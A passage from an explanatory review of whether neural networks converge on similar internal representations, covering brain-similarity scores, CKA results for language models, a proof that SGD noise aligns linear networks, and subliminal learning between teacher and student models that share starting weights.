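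Training roughly tripled the largest model's average brain-similarity score. Size had a smaller effect. Increasing the number of weights from 21 million to 1.1 billion raised the final score from 0.096 to 0.107. To test the effect of data, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of one architecture, each on 10 million images of either everyday scenes, cells under a microscope or the Earth from space. All three became more similar to the brain during training, but the copy trained on everyday scenes scored highest. The amount of data, the architecture and the objective were the same, so the kind of image must have mattered.

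Raugel and colleagues used only one training objective, so their experiment can't show how much the objective matters. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022) does compare objectives, testing self-supervised models against matching classifiers. The two kinds of model explained similar shares of the brain responses, but both did much worse on one set of test pictures than on another. In the later visual areas, for example, the self-supervised models explained 94% of the explainable variance on one set and 32% on the other, and the classifiers explained 87% and 28%.

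Similarity to the brain is also only indirect evidence that two networks are alike. If two models' similarity tables each have a correlation of 0.6 with the brain's table, the correlation between the models' tables could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. The two models could each match a different part of the brain's response.

Direct comparisons between vision models give mixed evidence on whether size makes networks alike. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) scores each model by roughly how widely other models share the dimensions of its representation. The score had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04 over 101 models) or with the number of weights (0.08 over 162 models). This seems to conflict with the trend that Huh and colleagues found, but the measures differ, and a trend would be hard to detect in a set of mostly competent models.

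The effect of size may also depend on architecture. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026), layers at similar relative depths tend to be most alike in DINOv3 models of every size, but size strongly affects the pattern of similarity in ConvNeXt, a convolutional design.

### Language models agree most on problems they fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that language models represented most problems less similarly when they could solve them, the opposite of what we might expect if success made networks alike. They tested 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main analysis compared the 91 pairs formed by the 14 smaller models. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the question, before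 the model began its answer.

| Condition with higher similarity | CKA | Condition with lower similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems (0–4 of the 14 models correct) | 0.897 | Easy problems (10–14 correct) | 0.830 |
| The two models give different answers | 0.951 | The two models give the same answer | 0.906 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 | Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 | Trained models | 0.612 |

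A nearest-neighbour measure and a variant of CCA also gave higher similarity scores on hard problems than on easy ones. The pattern held when the two largest models were included, with a CKA of 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones. Among four models without instruction training, CKA fell from 0.962 on problems none of them solved to 0.827 on problems they all solved.

The result varied by subject. CKA was 0.110 higher on hard science questions than on easy ones, and 0.084 higher on hard questions about misconceptions, but the difference was only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics, the pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and say it needs an independent test. The results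 for each subject are more reliable than the combined scores, because the hard and easy groups could contain different mixes of subjects.

To explain the pattern, Usama and Chang looked at attention, which a transformer uses to draw information from earlier tokens. Attention was more spread out on hard problems. If the models all average over most of the question instead of picking out particular words, their activations could become more alike. The evidence is a moderate correlation, and question length could contribute to it, because attention can spread more widely over a longer text.

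These results don't directly contradict the Platonic hypothesis. Huh and colleagues claim that better models are more alike, whereas Usama and Chang compared the same models on different problems. Stronger models could be more alike than weaker ones on every problem, even if the models in each group are most alike on the hardest problems.

The difference between layers before and after the decision point is much larger. Usama and Chang placed this point at the first layer from which a linear classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would be correct, which is not where the model chooses its answer. They conclude that models encode questions similarly but work out their answers differently. However, they also report an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers and don't explain how this fits with 0.274 after the decision point. We should be cautious about the size of the gap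 until someone resolves this.

They then tested whether models share information about correctness and use it. A classifier trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly did the same for another model with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information from the activations changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. But the information might only reflect how hard a question looks, and a model could lose that without changing its answer. The test therefore doesn't show that models don't use the information they share about the problem itself.

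### What untrained networks have in common

The untrained networks were more alike than the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture and that training makes the models less similar.

Wide layers could account for some of the high CKA. By the earlier formula $d/(n+d)$, two unrelated layers of 3,000 independent units would score about 0.94 on the 201 hard problems, 0.93 on the 224 easy ones and 0.79 on all 800. Real units are correlated, so width would inflate their scores less. This effect can't easily explain the gap between hard and easy problems, because the two groups are almost the same size. It might partly explain why trained models score 0.612 on all 800 problems but at least 0.83 on each smaller group, a difference that Usama and Chang don't discuss.

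Width can't explain the whole baseline, though. Untrained models also shared 59% of their nearest neighbours, compared with 44% for trained models. Chance would give less than 1%, so the untrained models must have had something real in common.

A likely source is the text itself. Suppose an untrained network gives every word $w$ a random vector $e_w$ and represents a question by the average of its word vectors. If $p_i(w)$ is the share of question $i$ made up of word $w$, and each of the $d$ entries in a vector has mean 0 and variance 1, the expected inner product between two questions is

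$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle h_i,h_j\rangle=d\sum_w p_i(w)\,p_j(w).$$

The sum depends on how many words the questions share, not on the network's particular weights, so two wide networks with different random vectors would produce nearly the same similarity matrix. Both would place two questions about trains close together without representing what a train is. Real transformers are more complicated, but with random weights their attention also tends to average over many tokens.

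Shuffling the inputs, as Gröger and colleagues do, would not remove this kind of similarity. It tests whether two networks' activations match on the same inputs, but not whether training produced the match. Their comparison of pictures with captions is less vulnerable to this problem, because an untrained vision model and an untrained language model have no words in common to preserve.

The baseline shows that we can't treat a raw score between language models as a measure of what they have learned. But the score could drop from 0.864 to 0.612 even if the models had learned something in common. Training could replace similarities based on shared words with similarities based on meaning. The score would then fall if trained models differed more in how they represent meaning than models with random weights differ in how they preserve words. Comparing trained language models with untrained ones,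 as Kornblith and colleagues did for image classifiers, would help test this.

### More capacity and simpler solutions

Huh and colleagues give two reasons, besides the number of tasks, why larger models might become more alike. Their capacity hypothesis is that a larger model is more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Two large models can then both learn that solution, whereas small ones may learn different approximations of it.

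Suppose the target function is zero between −1 and 1 and rises with slope 1 on either side. The output of a ReLU network with one hidden unit can bend only once, so it can follow the rise on only one side. One network might follow the left side and another the right, and their hidden units would respond to inputs on opposite sides. With two hidden units, both networks can match the target exactly.

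But there is more than one way to do so:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-2.$$

At $x=0$, the hidden activations are (0, 0) on the left-hand side and (1, 1) on the right-hand side. Like networks A and B in the copying task, two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

The simplicity hypothesis could fill this gap. Huh and colleagues argue that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger models, which leaves fewer solutions that training is likely to find. In the example, the squared weights and biases sum to 6 in the first version and 10 in the second, so a method that favours small weights would choose the first.

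A preference for simplicity can make networks alike internally only if it applies to their weights or activations, and not just to the function they compute. It could also make networks alike by leading them to the same shortcut, such as relying on colour to classify the coloured digits.

### How training noise can align linear networks

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove that noise in training can make linear networks alike without any difference in performance. Their network is

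$$f(x)=M^{O}W_D\cdots W_1M^{I}x.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ to $W_D$ but leaves fixed the invertible matrices $M^{I}$ and $M^{O}$, which represent other parts of a larger network. Two networks can differ in depth, width, $M^{I}$ and $M^{O}$. They can also receive the same data through different invertible transformations, which is a simple model of the same scene appearing in different forms.

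Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each training step from only a few examples. When the targets contain random noise, individual examples keep pushing the weights around even after the network has reached the lowest average loss. Ziyin and Chuang use an established approximation in which SGD with step size $\eta$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\nabla\ell$ is its gradient. Among equally accurate solutions, this favours the ones that individual examples disturb least.

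We can calculate this effect for networks A and B. If the noise in each target entry is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared gradient is

$$4\sigma^2\big(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\big).$$

The bracket contains the same two terms that determine robustness to weight noise, so the average squared gradient is $16\sigma^2$ for A and about $812\sigma^2$ for B. SGD would therefore tend to drift from B towards a solution like A.

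The general proof uses the same freedom that separates A from B. Ziyin and Chuang insert an invertible matrix between two neighbouring layers and cancel it with its inverse, which changes the gradients but not the output. The gradient term is smallest when the two layers' contributions balance. Let the targets be $y=Gx+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise, and let $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_\epsilon$ hold the average products of the entries of $x$ and $\epsilon$. Factor the matrix $\sqrt{\Sigma_\epsilon}\,G\sqrt{\Sigma_x}$ as $USQ^{\top}$, its singular value decomposition. Up to overall scale, the activations in every trained layer are then

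$$h(x)=R\sqrt{S}\,Q^{\top}\Sigma_x^{-1/2}x,$$

where $R$ is a rotation. Apart from $R$ and the scale, nothing in this formula depends on the network's depth, width, fixed matrices or form of input. Every layer of one network therefore matches every layer of the other up to rotation and scale.

The assumptions are strict. Both networks must be linear and reach the lowest value of the modified loss. Their layers must be wide enough to represent the target map. The noise must be independent of the input and affect every direction of the output. The two forms of input must also contain exactly the same information, a condition that pictures and their captions don't meet.

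Ziyin and Chuang list several ways the alignment can fail. Transforming the targets differently for each network breaks it, as does giving one network information that the other lacks. A network can also get stuck at a worse solution, or the ideal solution may be too steep for training to reach with its step size.

Weight decay, a common way to shrink weights during training, also breaks the alignment. When weight decay replaces the gradient term, the hidden activations depend on the form of the input and on the layer. But weight decay can still align networks that receive the same data in the same form, as it would in Braun and colleagues' two-layer networks.

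Ziyin and Chuang argue that their result is unrelated to the capacity or simplicity hypotheses, because all the optimal solutions compute the same function. That rules out a preference for simple functions, but the gradient term favours small activations and small readout weights, which we could still call a preference for simple implementations.

Experiments confirm the result for linear networks. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports that two linear networks trained on differently transformed images of digits became perfectly aligned at every pair of layers. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which develops the theory more fully, finds clearly positive but imperfect alignment for nonlinear networks. Perfect alignment between all layers would be strange in an ordinary classifier, whose early and late layers compute different things. It is possible in the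 linear model because the middle layers only rotate their inputs.

### Starting from the same weights

SGD's noise matters in the proof partly because it lets a network forget its starting point. If training took infinitely small steps along the average gradient, the difference

$$W_{i+1}^{\top}W_{i+1}-W_iW_i^{\top}$$

would never change. For network A, this difference is zero, while for network B its largest entry is about 200. A network that started with B's difference could never become A, however long it trained. Two networks with different starting weights could therefore learn the same function and keep different representations.

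Experiments on subliminal learning show how much a shared starting point can matter. Cloud and colleagues coined the term in 2025 for cases where a student network picks up a teacher's abilities or habits from seemingly unrelated data. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes one such experiment in detail. The teacher and student start with identical weights, and each has ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits without any training on the extra outputs. The student then learns to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise.

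*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a student network with three extra outputs that classified more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with about 10% by guessing. The student never saw a digit, a label or the teacher's ten digit outputs during training. Cloud and colleagues found that this kind of transfer largely depended on the teacher and student having the same starting weights.

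A short calculation shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's weights during its training, and let $J$ hold the derivatives of the extra outputs with respect to the weights at the shared starting point. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

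$$\delta=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The training step can't move the student's weights against the direction in which the teacher's weights moved, and it usually moves them partly in that direction. This holds even for noise images, because the teacher's outputs for them also depend on the weights that changed. If the student and teacher start with different weights, the difference in their outputs also reflects those starting weights, and the guarantee no longer holds.

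The student's accuracy shows that its hidden layers had learned to separate digits in a way its digit outputs could use. Many different hidden layers could produce the same three outputs on random noise, so matching outputs can't be the whole explanation. The shared starting point determined which of those hidden layers the student was likely to reach. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that accuracy stayed close to 10% when the student could change only its biases, so adding a constant to each unit was not enough.

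Language models can show a similar effect. In one setup, a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers sometimes shows the same obsession. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. That criticism doesn't apply to the digit experiment, which works when all the student's weights are trained.

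Shared starting weights also complicate comparisons between language models, because developers often train several models from the same base model. Two such models may resemble each other because they inherited its representations, so their similarity is weak evidence that independently trained networks would develop similar ones.
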